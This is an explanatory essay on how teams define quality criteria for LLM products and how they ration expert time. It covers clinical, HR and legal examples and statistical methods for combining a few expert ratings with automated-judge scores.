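People who can't agree on an ideal answer may still agree on what would be unacceptable. The data scientist who used system-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering, started there. Applied to a tool that writes clinical notes, the steps he described might produce this (the example is invented):

1. Unwanted event: a patient receives a drug to which they are allergic.
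2. Hazard: the note omits an allergy or records that the patient has none.
3. Requirement: the note lists every allergy the patient reports and none that the patient denies.
4. Tests: consultations in which a patient mentions an allergy in passing, corrects an earlier answer, or explains that a suspected allergy turned out to be something else.

A failed test shows which requirement the product did not meet, but not whether the transcription, the prompt or the model lost the allergy. The data scientist was therefore optimistic in saying that the team can then "immediately intervene". But anyone can see why the test matters, so a bad result is harder to dismiss than a low groundedness score.

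This method also works before the product has generated anything. But it covers only the failures people think of, and it does little to define a good note. A note could meet every safety requirement and still be too long for a busy doctor to read.

### Building a checklist from complaints

Users' comments can reveal faults that a planning meeting would miss. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) had an LLM turn about 7,700 comments from clinicians into 97 yes-or-no questions. The comments were about the diagnosis and treatment section of notes written by an AI product from Abridge, where most of the researchers worked. Merging similar questions and removing those that did not apply to every visit, or that needed other parts of the note, left 50 questions.

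The researchers then tested whether an automated judge could apply each question. They took ten notes that passed the question, had an LLM rewrite them to fail, and kept the question if the judge marked at least seven of the rewritten notes as failing. From the 40 questions that remained, they selected 25 that together covered most of the comments with little overlap.

For comparison with the feedback checklist, an LLM wrote ten generic questions without seeing any of the comments. In 109 pairs of notes that clinical experts had compared, the preferred notes scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist but not on the generic one. The feedback checklist also detected repeated and shuffled sentences, which the generic one did not. Clinicians complain about repetition and poor organisation, whereas the generic questions are all about medical content.

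The other comparisons are less convincing. An LLM judged that the feedback checklist covered 98.8% of the comments, but the generic checklist covered 97.8%. The researchers also used the checklists to predict whether a clinician had given one star or five, and reported 70% accuracy for the feedback checklist and 62% for the generic one. Of the 1,793 ratings, 1,113 were one star, so always guessing one star would also be about 62% accurate. The predictions relied on which questions matched the clinician's comment, not on whether the note passed them, so they don't show that the checklist can predict ratings for notes without comments.

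One of the ten questions that failed the judge test was whether the note avoided unnecessary and speculative language. Clinicians may care a great deal about that, so a team should give such questions to a human reviewer instead of dropping them. The judge may not have caused these failures, because Zhou and colleagues did not verify that the rewritten notes broke the criteria. They also point out that a checklist built from feedback may leave out anything that users never mention. A clinician who overlooks a missing allergy won't complain about it, so teams have good reason to combine the checklist with a list of unwanted events.

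### Inferring criteria from examples and edits

Attune, the scoring tool in *Who's Keeping Score?*, uses an LLM to draft criteria for an expert to correct. The LLM compares pairs of items, such as student essays, and gives reasons for each preference. Attune merges the reasons into criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. The expert can then edit the criteria, or drag an essay to a different score and have Attune recalculate the rest.

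The researchers tested Attune on three collections that experts had already scored. The table shows how often Attune and an ordinary scoring prompt each gave exactly the same score as the experts.

| Task | Prompt | Attune | Prompt with written guidelines | Attune with written guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency of 86 patients, scored 1 to 4 | 36% | 60% | 78% | 86% |
| Persuasiveness of 500 essays, scored 1 to 6 | 12% | 18% | 41% | 58% |
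| Relevance of 500 products, scored 0 to 2 | 54% | 56% | 56% | 62% |

Attune did better than the prompt in every comparison. But for patients and essays, adding the collections' own guidelines usually helped more than switching from the prompt to Attune. On essays without guidelines, Attune's 18% was barely better than picking one of six scores at random. Its inferred criteria were therefore a poor substitute for a standard experts had already written down. The researchers also matched the guidelines to Attune's criteria by hand, so some of the gain with guidelines depended on that manual work.

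Eight experts in health care, law, education and AI evaluation then tried Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. On average, they rated both the scoring quality and their sense of control 4 out of 5, but they had no other tool for comparison. An emergency surgeon added age to the criteria because blood loss is more serious in children. Most experts quickly accepted the list and rarely returned to it. Some added a criterion, saw that no item met it, and took this as a sign that the list was already complete. This is weak evidence of completeness, because Attune can find only qualities that appear in the items it compares. The researchers warn that tidy scores and criteria can create "a false sense of objectivity".

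The experts also wanted to combine criteria in different ways. The surgeon wanted altered consciousness to count for more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant wanted to add points for personal reflection and subtract points for grammatical errors. A list of criteria therefore doesn't fully define what good means until someone decides how to combine them.

ValiAssist infers criteria from an expert's edits. When an instructor edits AI-written feedback, the tool proposes a rule with a condition and an action. For example, a rule might add an invitation to office hours when a student's code has severe problems and the feedback does not mention office hours. The instructor can see which words triggered the rule, correct the rule, and apply it to other students' feedback.

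Sixteen instructors used both ValiAssist and a version in which they described criteria in ordinary language. The feedback they approved met 91% of their criteria with ValiAssist and 57% with the other version. After they repaired faulty criteria, the criteria were right in 77% of test cases with ValiAssist, compared with 32%. They also edited their criteria more while checking feedback with ValiAssist, an average of 2.75 times compared with 0.44.

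The two versions differed in how they displayed criteria as well as in how instructors created them, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from learning from edits. Five of the 16 still preferred to write criteria in words, which seems sensible for someone who already has a clear rule in mind.

In a separate test without instructors to correct mistakes, the inferred rules were right about whether feedback needed changing in 68% of 240 cases, compared with 65% for an automated judge working from people's written descriptions of what they wanted. The judge caught 99% of the feedback that needed changing, compared with 69% for the inferred rules, but raised more false alarms. The 91% in the main study was therefore probably due in large part to instructors checking and repairing the rules. That figure also measures whether the feedback followed the instructors' criteria, and nobody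 tested whether students learned more from the feedback.

### Whose standard counts?

Any of these methods can produce clear criteria that other people reject. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, one person thought the intake chatbot should not waste time telling patients it was sorry they felt unwell, while two others saw such statements as empathy. An interviewee who worked on legal document analysis told van der Maden and colleagues that his employer cared most about avoiding made-up statements, while the vendor and the users probably had other priorities. He said the technical staff were concerned with the system's settings.

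Experts in the same field disagree too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated LLM-written financial analysis. They agreed more about relevance and factual accuracy than about clarity and completeness, but agreement on all four was below the usual thresholds for reliability.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a shared rubric, then separately rated 360 LLM replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from disagreement and error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies concerning suicide and self-harm than about those concerning ADHD.

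Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had a coherent outlook. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third emphasised cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user.

Their sharpest disagreement was about whether replies made the chatbot's limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies the first rated 4, the third rated 163 a 2. Those ratings average 3, the same as for a reply both consider mediocre, so the average doesn't show whether the team needs to rewrite the reply or decide on the standard.

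Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. That is partly right, but the psychiatrists had to give one score while considering at least two questions. A team could ask separately whether the reply includes a disclaimer that it came from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree with each other on both. They would still disagree about whether the disclaimer should be compulsory, but someone responsible for the product could decide that once, instead of leaving the disagreement hidden in hundreds of averages.

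Other conflicts are harder to separate, such as how much warmth to give up for caution when someone mentions suicide. Here the team should report each expert's ratings separately and name the person who decides. The study shows that experts can use the same rubric consistently and still apply different standards, but with three psychiatrists it can't show how common each outlook is.

Some disputes are easier to settle if the team decides who has the final say on each quality. For example, a lawyer can judge better than a user whether a legal answer is correct, but the user is the better judge of whether it is patronising.

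### Does the agreed criterion still measure the original quality?

Teams that prefer criteria on which people easily agree may overlook a product's weaknesses. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a university policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness and correctness. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.89 for groundedness and 0.69 for correctness. The chatbot's mean score was also higher for groundedness, at about 1.63 against 1.24.

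The groundedness ratings left out four questions designed to trick the chatbot, but leaving them out can't explain the gap. Even if all four had scored zero for correctness, the mean for the other 39 would be only 1.37. A team that kept only the criterion with better agreement would have made its chatbot look better and missed some wrong answers.

Evaluators can also give the same score while interpreting the criteria differently. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating LLM answers sometimes treated groundedness as depth, and gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous. Teams could find these differences by asking evaluators to explain their scores on a few answers that everyone scored the same.

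The accounting-software team could check its criterion for patronising replies by showing 40 new replies, with the messages that prompted them, to several people like the original tester. Without seeing the criterion, these people would mark any reply that felt patronising. Suppose they mark 12 replies, and the criterion flags eight of those and two others. It has then missed four patronising replies and wrongly flagged two. If all four missed replies end with "Does that make sense?", the team can add a rule about such questions and test it on another batch. If the criterion still misses many replies that people find patronising, the team should label the score "unneeded explanation or reassurance", because that is all it measures.

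## How do teams ration expert time?

Teams need experts both to define a good answer and to check whether a product gives one, but most teams can get only a few hours of expert time. They have to choose which judgements need an expert and find a way to make the rest without one.

### Why expert time is scarce

Teams often build an LLM product because specialists in its subject are overworked, and those same specialists are the people best placed to test it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues report that organisations adopt agents to make up for staff shortages and to take over routine work that takes up experts' time. One agent, for example, helps clinicians obtain insurance approval.

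Experts are also expensive. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, put clinicians' time at $100 an hour. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a benchmark for medical LLMs in Japan, physicians received about 860,000 yen for 80 test cases. The plan allowed an hour per case, half for writing and half for two reviewers.

Long outputs are slow to judge. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts compared unlabelled work by people and models, taking over an hour per comparison on average. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a benchmark of legal questions. It allows 10 to 20 minutes per question for a first pass, and another 20 to 40 for legal review of difficult ones.

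Some teams, such as those in insurance underwriting, must also create the cases before anyone can judge them. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed took months to create its first 40 or so cases, then six more months to reach about 100.

| Source | What experts do | Time per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Write and check a rubric for one clinical case | 18 minutes | 919 hours for 3,108 rubrics |
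| *JHealthBench-L* | Write and review a medical test case | 60 minutes (planned) | About 80 hours for 80 cases |
| *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* | Check the answers to a legal question | 30 to 60 minutes (estimated) | 125 to 250 hours for 250 questions |
| *GDPval* | Compare pieces of professional work | Over an hour | Not stated |

Only the figures from Shah and colleagues concern a commercial product, and the legal figures are a budget for work nobody had yet done. Time per item can also understate the cost. Shah and colleagues calculate $29.50 for each rubric that passed their checks, but they selected only 1,646 rubrics for the final dataset, which works out to about 34 minutes and $56 for each rubric they used.

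### What experts, lay users and LLMs each notice

A team can save expert time by finding out which criteria only experts can write. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five LLMs. Five of the lay users had received professional dietary advice, and the other five had had help from a tutor or teaching assistant.

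Each person worked through three scenarios in one subject. The nutrition scenarios were about breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. In the algebra scenarios, an LLM had to give a student a hint, comment on a mistake or explain a concept. Participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and adding or revising criteria. The LLMs went through the same two steps with deliberately simple instructions. Three researchers sorted all the criteria by theme.

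The experts' first criteria drew on knowledge that was not in the prompt. One dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay users cared more about cost, plain language and layout. The LLMs' criteria mostly restated the prompt. For weight loss, one LLM wrote a criterion against harmful or unsustainable diets but didn't name any, whereas a dietitian named ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting.

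After reading the answers, experts and lay users added criteria about what was missing or wrong. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, so she added a criterion banning paleo diets and carb cycling. The LLMs' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained, and some contradicted the experts. For example, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but an LLM's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps.

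The table shows the average number of nutrition criteria per participant on four of the themes, before and after reading answers.

| Theme | Dietitians | Lay users | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | None | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | None |
| Being easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
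| Visual layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Before reading any answers, only the dietitians thought of asking users about themselves. They wrote nothing about clarity or layout until they had seen some answers, and lay users could have covered much of that for less money.

### A workflow in stages

Szymanski and colleagues propose dividing the work as follows:

1. Before anyone looks at outputs, experts write detailed criteria from the task alone. LLMs add routine checks that an answer covers everything in the prompt, and help people reword vague criteria.
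2. Once there are outputs, lay users write criteria about clarity, tone and layout. They do this during usability tests, which the team would probably run anyway.
3. If there is enough money, experts also read outputs. They mark errors and omissions instead of giving quick scores.

The researchers have not tried this workflow in a real project or tested whether criteria from the different sources make grading more reliable.

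Asking experts for criteria before they read a model's answers is sensible, because the answers can't yet have influenced their standards. The study's results are also a reason to have experts revisit their criteria after reading the answers. The dietitians wrote or revised more safety criteria after reading answers than before. Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the ban on paleo diets and carb cycling came directly from reading a bad answer. Skipping the second step would have saved 15 of the 25 minutes per scenario but lost that criterion. A team that doesn't have time for both steps in every scenario could do both for a few of the riskiest.

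The findings about LLMs are the most dated. The models were from 2024 and received one simple prompt, so a current model given the profession's guidelines as well might generate more specific criteria. An expert would still have to check them, but checking a list usually takes less time than writing one.

### Developers standing in for experts

InstructAI's developers took over rating replies when experts found it too tedious. This saves nearly all the expert hours that rating would take, but the developers miss errors that take subject knowledge to recognise. Having two developers rate the same replies won't expose these errors if both lack the same knowledge. To find them, the team needs someone with that knowledge to rate some of the replies without seeing the developers' ratings.

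*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a check of this kind. The researchers' system generates questions about a telecom company's customer data, along with database queries meant to answer them. Two of the researchers graded 234 queries as faithful or unfaithful to the question. An independent person who knew the query language then graded all 234 without seeing the researchers' grades, and agreed with them on 95.7%.

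That is good evidence for this task, where people can often settle a disagreement by comparing the query with the question, but teaching advice has no equivalent check. The independent grader may also have known less than the company's analysts about what the data meant, in which case all three graders could have made the same mistake.

Before a team judges its developers' ratings against an expert's, it needs to know how much experts disagree with each other. In *MATRI* (2026), three medical experts rated answers from a maternal health assistant. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication quality. A developer whose communication ratings differ from one expert's may therefore match that expert as closely as another expert would.

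*MATRI* also shows how to measure disagreement without having every expert rate every answer. All three experts rated about 31% of the 59 answers, two rated 42%, and one rated the remaining 27%. That took about 120 ratings, about a third fewer than the 177 needed if all three had rated every answer.

Existing records cannot always replace expert review. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) considered using the codes that British doctors' practices enter after reviewing a patient's medicines. Medication changed within three months of 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem, and of 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The codes were therefore no use as an answer key, so an experienced clinician who had no part in developing the system reviewed every analysed case.

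### Experts write the criteria and a judge applies them

An expert can write down a standard once and have an automated judge apply it many times. Shah and colleagues did this for Hyperscribe, a product from Canvas Medical that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, with two working separately on each.

A clinician first read the transcript and the patient's history, then compared three to five notes from different versions of the product. After choosing the best and worst notes, the clinician wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. The judge then scored each of these two notes three times against the rubric, to test whether it could reproduce the clinician's preference. The rubric passed only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst.

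The team then reused the rubrics on seven versions of the product, with ten notes per case each time, or about 57,600 notes in all. Grading them by hand would have taken clinicians about 4,800 hours, assuming five minutes per note. They instead spent 919 hours over five months, including their training. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that each new version cost about $3,600 in computing.

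A rubric that passes the test can still miss faults that neither of the two notes contained, including new faults that appear in later versions. The test may also encourage trivial criteria. When the best and worst notes were similar, one clinician felt pressure to find "a distinction without a difference" so that the rubric would pass.

Clinicians had trouble writing criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions and who was speaking. Confusion about who was speaking caused a serious error in live use, when the product recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The clinician using the product reported it. A team that doesn't want to wait for such reports could have a clinician choose the best and worst of a new version's notes for a few cases, then check whether the old rubrics still score the best notes higher.

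The judge may also misapply a criterion that the expert wrote well. *RubricsTree* (2026) compares two kinds of instructions for an automated judge that grades personal health agents. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with six medical experts was 0.43 with a set of broad principles already in use in industry, and 0.79 with small yes-or-no criteria. Experts can therefore save time later by splitting their criteria into small yes-or-no questions at the start.

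Shah and colleagues also had an LLM write a rubric for each case, for about two cents each. They measured how similarly two rubrics ranked the ten notes for a case, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Versions of the product | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and an LLM's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

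The median score rose from about 84% in the first four versions to about 95% in the last three, mainly after a change to newer models. Shah and colleagues note that good notes are harder to rank, which explains why the clinicians' rubrics agreed less. They generated only one LLM rubric per case, so the notes changed and the LLM's rubrics did not, although they conclude that those rubrics improved.

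The LLM's rubrics did clearly worse in the first four versions, when there were more poor notes to identify, so they are risky for evaluating an early product or detecting a bad update. The team also didn't run the best-and-worst test on them, which only about half of the clinicians' rubrics passed. Shah and colleagues recommend using LLM rubrics for wide routine coverage and clinicians' rubrics to check them, which seems reasonable if the clinicians' share stays large enough to reveal a difference between the two. Canvas Medical funded the work, and four of the researchers were its employees or contractors.

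### Sending experts only the doubtful cases

The third approach is to let an automated judge handle the easy cases. Pan and colleagues describe how this works at companies that use such judges on live output. The judge scores its confidence in every final response. The system automatically accepts responses that score above a preset threshold and sends the rest to an expert. Experts also check a random share of the accepted responses, for example 5%, and the developers use the experts' findings to revise the prompts and settings.

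Liu and colleagues have three different models grade each database query. They treat disagreement as a sign of doubt and send only those queries to people. All three models agreed on 89.7% of the 234 queries, so people would have had to grade about one in ten.

The researchers estimated that 1,000 queries cost $31 for the models and $15 to $30 for human labour. However, at their stated rates of $10 to $20 an hour and three queries a minute, the labour would cost only about $5 to $11. The saving depends heavily on who does the grading. If a clinician paid $100 an hour spent five minutes on each of the 100 doubtful cases, the labour would cost over $800.

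This arrangement misses errors when all the judges make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues' agreement figures imply that about ten of the 210 unanimous verdicts were wrong, and no person would have reviewed those ten. They had deliberately included many contested queries, so the error rate in everyday use is probably lower. Adding a fourth, weaker judge would not have been a practical fix, because it disagreed with the others so often that only 29% of verdicts remained unanimous.

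Estimates of the time saved sometimes leave out the time it takes to find confident errors. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a platform for grading students' handwritten work, where instructors review every low-confidence grade and correct the roughly 5% of high-confidence grades that may be wrong. The paper reports a saving of 40% to 80% of grading time, but its formula doesn't include the time spent reading high-confidence grades that turn out to be right. Instructors can't tell which 5% are wrong without reading some of the others, so they either save less time or leave errors in place.

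### Why experts also need a random sample

If a judge sends the expert only the answers it is unsure about, the expert never sees the errors it makes with high confidence. For example, the company-policy assistant's rubric still leaves out the rule against claiming for alcohol. When the assistant tells an employee that wine counts towards the €40 dinner allowance, the judge passes the answer with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold would send the expert more borderline answers about receipts and deadlines, but probably none about wine.

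Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers in a week, and the judge is unsure about 100. A specialist in the HR department reads all 100 and finds 40 wrong. The specialist also reads a random 5% of the other 900, or 45 answers, and finds two wrong, both about wine. Each sampled answer represents 20, so about 40 of the 900 are probably wrong, as many as among the doubtful cases. An estimate based on two wrong answers is very rough, but even one would have been enough to reveal the rule missing from the rubric. The team can now add it and run the judge on all 900 again.

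The random sample is the team's only expert check on 90% of the assistant's answers. If the specialist has less time the following week, it would be safer to shrink the sample than to drop it, even though 43 of its 45 answers were fine. The sampled answers should be mixed in with the doubtful cases, unmarked, so that the specialist reads both equally carefully. The sample must still be chosen at random, because a confident judge's errors may look ordinary, and people choosing answers themselves could pass over them.

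The audit by Liu and colleagues shows that reading only the cases a judge selects can mislead. It began because the company's analysts kept finding good queries among those the judge had rejected. The judge often treated legitimate codes in the data as invalid grades. On 234 queries, most of which the judge had rejected, its agreement with the researchers' grades was 0.04 after correction for chance. On a random sample of 200 it was 0.42, which is still poor but better than the rejected queries suggested.

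The more dangerous mistake would have been to keep reading only rejected queries after an attempted repair. The researchers tried removing the preview of the query's results from the judge's prompt, since the codes appeared there. The share of good queries that the judge wrongly rejected fell from 77% to 7%, but the share of bad queries that it accepted rose from 14% to 60%. Analysts who read only rejected queries would have seen far fewer mistakes and could easily have concluded that the judge was fixed. A random sample would have included some of the bad queries that the judge accepted. The team eventually replaced the model, and the new judge's agreement on the random sample was 0.94.

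A small random sample will still miss most rare faults, including some that could seriously harm someone. To catch these, a team can send every answer on certain topics to an expert, however confident the judge is. A clinical product might do this whenever a patient mentions an allergy. The team's list of things that must never happen is a good source of such topics.

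## How much can a few expert ratings establish?

An expert who reads a random sample can find faults that an automated judge misses, but a small sample gives only a rough idea of how often a product gets things right. Suppose an HR specialist has two hours to rate answers from the company-policy assistant. At three minutes per answer, the specialist can rate 40, which the team picks at random from the past month. Of these, 32 pass, or 80%.

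### The margin of error on 40 ratings

A different random 40 would probably give a slightly different pass rate. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% margin of error, calculated so that about 95% of samples would produce a range containing the true rate. For a pass rate *p* in a sample of *n*, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 40, the margin of error is 12.4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 92%.

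This formula is an approximation for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such methods usually make error bars too small when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred cases. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared the alternatives in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for pass rates in small samples. Here the Wilson interval runs from 65% to 90%, close to the simple formula's result. The choice of method matters more when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 40 answers had passed, the simple formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

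Suppose the developers change the assistant's prompt, and the true pass rate rises from 80% to 85%. A second sample of 40 would almost certainly not reveal this, because the margin of error on the difference between the two samples is about 17 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the specialist would have to rate about 900 answers from each version, which would take 90 hours. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same questions requires fewer ratings. But even if the new prompt fixed some failing answers and made no passing answers fail, the specialist would still have to rate both versions' answers to about 150 questions, which would take 15 hours.

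Teams that pick whichever option scores higher on a small sample will often be wrong. Arawjo ran eight prompts for sorting support tickets on 120 tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of those tickets at random. The prompt with the highest score on the 20 was an inferior one 43% of the time.

Forty ratings are much better for finding common faults. A fault that occurs in 5% of answers has an 87% chance of appearing at least once among the 40. Forty ratings can also show whether the assistant meets a required pass rate, if the result is far from that threshold. If the team required a pass rate of only 60% to start a small trial, 32 passes out of 40 would be good evidence that the assistant met it.

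### Adding an automated judge's scores

The team also has an automated judge grade 2,000 further answers. It could simply report the judge's pass rate, but that would include the judge's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions. Applied here, the judge also grades the 40 answers that the specialist rated, and the team uses them to measure the judge's average error. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0:

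combined estimate = judge's mean on the 2,000 + mean of (expert's rating − judge's rating) on the 40

Suppose the judge passes 88% of the 2,000 answers. On the 40 that the specialist also rated, it passes four that the specialist fails and fails one that the specialist passes. The correction is −3/40, or −7.5 points, which the team can apply without knowing why the judge is lenient. The combined estimate is 80.5%.

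The variance of the estimate, which determines its margin, has two parts:

variance = (variance of the expert − judge differences)/40 + (variance of the judge's ratings)/2,000

If a judge agrees with the specialist on 90% of answers, wrongly passing 5% and wrongly failing 5%, the differences between their ratings have a variance of 0.1. If the judge also passes 80% of answers, its ratings have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The estimate's variance is then 0.1/40 + 0.16/2,000 = 0.00258, and its margin of error is 1.96 × √0.00258, or about 10 percentage points.

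Without the automatic judge, the specialist would have had to rate 62 answers to get the same margin (0.16/0.00258), so grading 2,000 answers automatically saved about an hour of expert time. Grading 20,000 would hardly reduce the margin further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 differences. A more accurate judge would help much more. With 97% agreement, the margin would fall to about 5.6 points, the same as if the specialist had rated about 190 answers.

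Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific datasets that already had trusted labels, most of which they hid. With a computer-vision model's predictions, they needed 189 human-labelled images to establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without the predictions. In a study of gene activity, adding predictions reduced the number of labels needed only from 900 to 764. In every application, treating the predictions as correct gave a range that missed the true value.

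A poor judge can make the combined estimate less precise than the expert's ratings alone. In the HR example, this happens when agreement falls below about 84%. *PPI++* (2023) addresses the problem by giving the judge's ratings an adjustable weight. The judge's pass rate on the 40 is subtracted from its pass rate on the 2,000, and the difference is multiplied by the weight and added to the specialist's pass rate. A weight of 1 gives the original combined estimate, and a weight of 0 uses only the specialist's ratings. With 90% agreement, the best weight is about two-thirds, which gives a margin of 9.1 points.

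In large samples, this weighted version never does worse than the ratings alone. But the team has to estimate the weight from the same few ratings, and *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than ordinary methods when labels were very scarce. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each version of a product, and the accompanying software does not calculate a result from fewer than 15.

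Small samples can also make a judge look perfect. If the true agreement is 97%, there is a 30% chance that the specialist and the judge agree on all 40 answers. When they do, the formula gives a margin of less than two points, which is far too small. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. That widens the margin to about 6.8 points.

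### Agreement and kappa

A judge that passed every answer would agree with the specialist 80% of the time without catching a single bad one. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the actual agreement with what chance would produce. If the specialist and the judge each passed 80% of answers independently of each other, they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, for a total agreement of 68%. With 90% agreement:

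kappa = (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69

The judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero. Kappa also depends on the pass rate. If the expert and the judge both passed 95% of answers, 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.05. So when a product improves, its judge's kappa can fall even if the judge agrees with the expert as often as before.

When the expert and the judge pass the same share of answers, kappa equals the correlation between their ratings, *ρ*. This is useful for planning, because Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert ratings the weighted estimate is worth:

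effective number of ratings = *n*/(1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of expert ratings and *N* is the total number of answers. With 40 ratings among 2,040 answers and *ρ* = 0.69, the result is about 75. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, and abandoning it below 0.2. The judge in the example has a *ρ*² of 0.47. To reach a margin of five points, the specialist would need to rate about 137 answers with the judge's help, or 246 without it. This would take seven hours instead of twelve, which is a worthwhile saving, but the specialist has only two hours available.

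A judge's raw scores can mislead even when its kappa with expert raters is respectable. Arawjo used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average score from six LLM judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters' scores, which researchers commonly call "substantial agreement". Yet a standard test on the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), because the judges had been a little generous on one topic and a little harsh on another.

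Kappa calculated over all the essays together could not show this. Arawjo combined the judges' scores with the human ratings and repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays to rate. The corrected test showed a difference in only 5% of these runs, which is the rate of false findings it is designed to allow.

### Correcting for wrong passes and wrong fails

Another approach is to treat the judge like a medical test with two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passes. Specificity is the share of the expert's fails that the judge also fails. With 90% agreement and balanced errors, the 40 answers might divide like this:

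| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist passes | 30 | 2 |
| Specialist fails | 2 | 6 |

Sensitivity is 30/32, or 94%, but specificity is only 6/8, or 75%. The judge misses a quarter of the bad answers. The team can use the two rates to correct the judge's pass rate:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 80% of the 2,000 answers, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.9375 + 0.75 − 1), which is also 80%. If it passes 85% the following month, the corrected rate rises to 87%, because the judge's errors make real changes look smaller.

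The weak point is specificity, which here rests on eight failures. Its own 95% interval runs from 41% to 93%. If the judge had caught five of the eight bad answers instead of six, the corrected pass rate would be 76% instead of 80%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and give a formula for its margin that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. In this example the correction is less precise than ignoring the judge:

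| Method | Margin with 90% agreement | Margin with 97% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's 40 ratings alone | 12.4 points | 12.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 13.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Combined estimate | 10.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Combined estimate with the best weight | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples the combined estimate is always at least as precise as this correction, provided the expert rates a random sample. They also tested the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 each time) and two LLM judges. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave 90% intervals that were 76 to 96 points wide on average, and the weighted estimate gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. These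 judges were too inaccurate to be worth adding, since by the ordinary formula the 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide.

Lee and colleagues found much the same on votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the seven judges they tried would have made their corrected estimate more precise than one based on human votes alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision. A team therefore has to check whether a judge helps on its own task.

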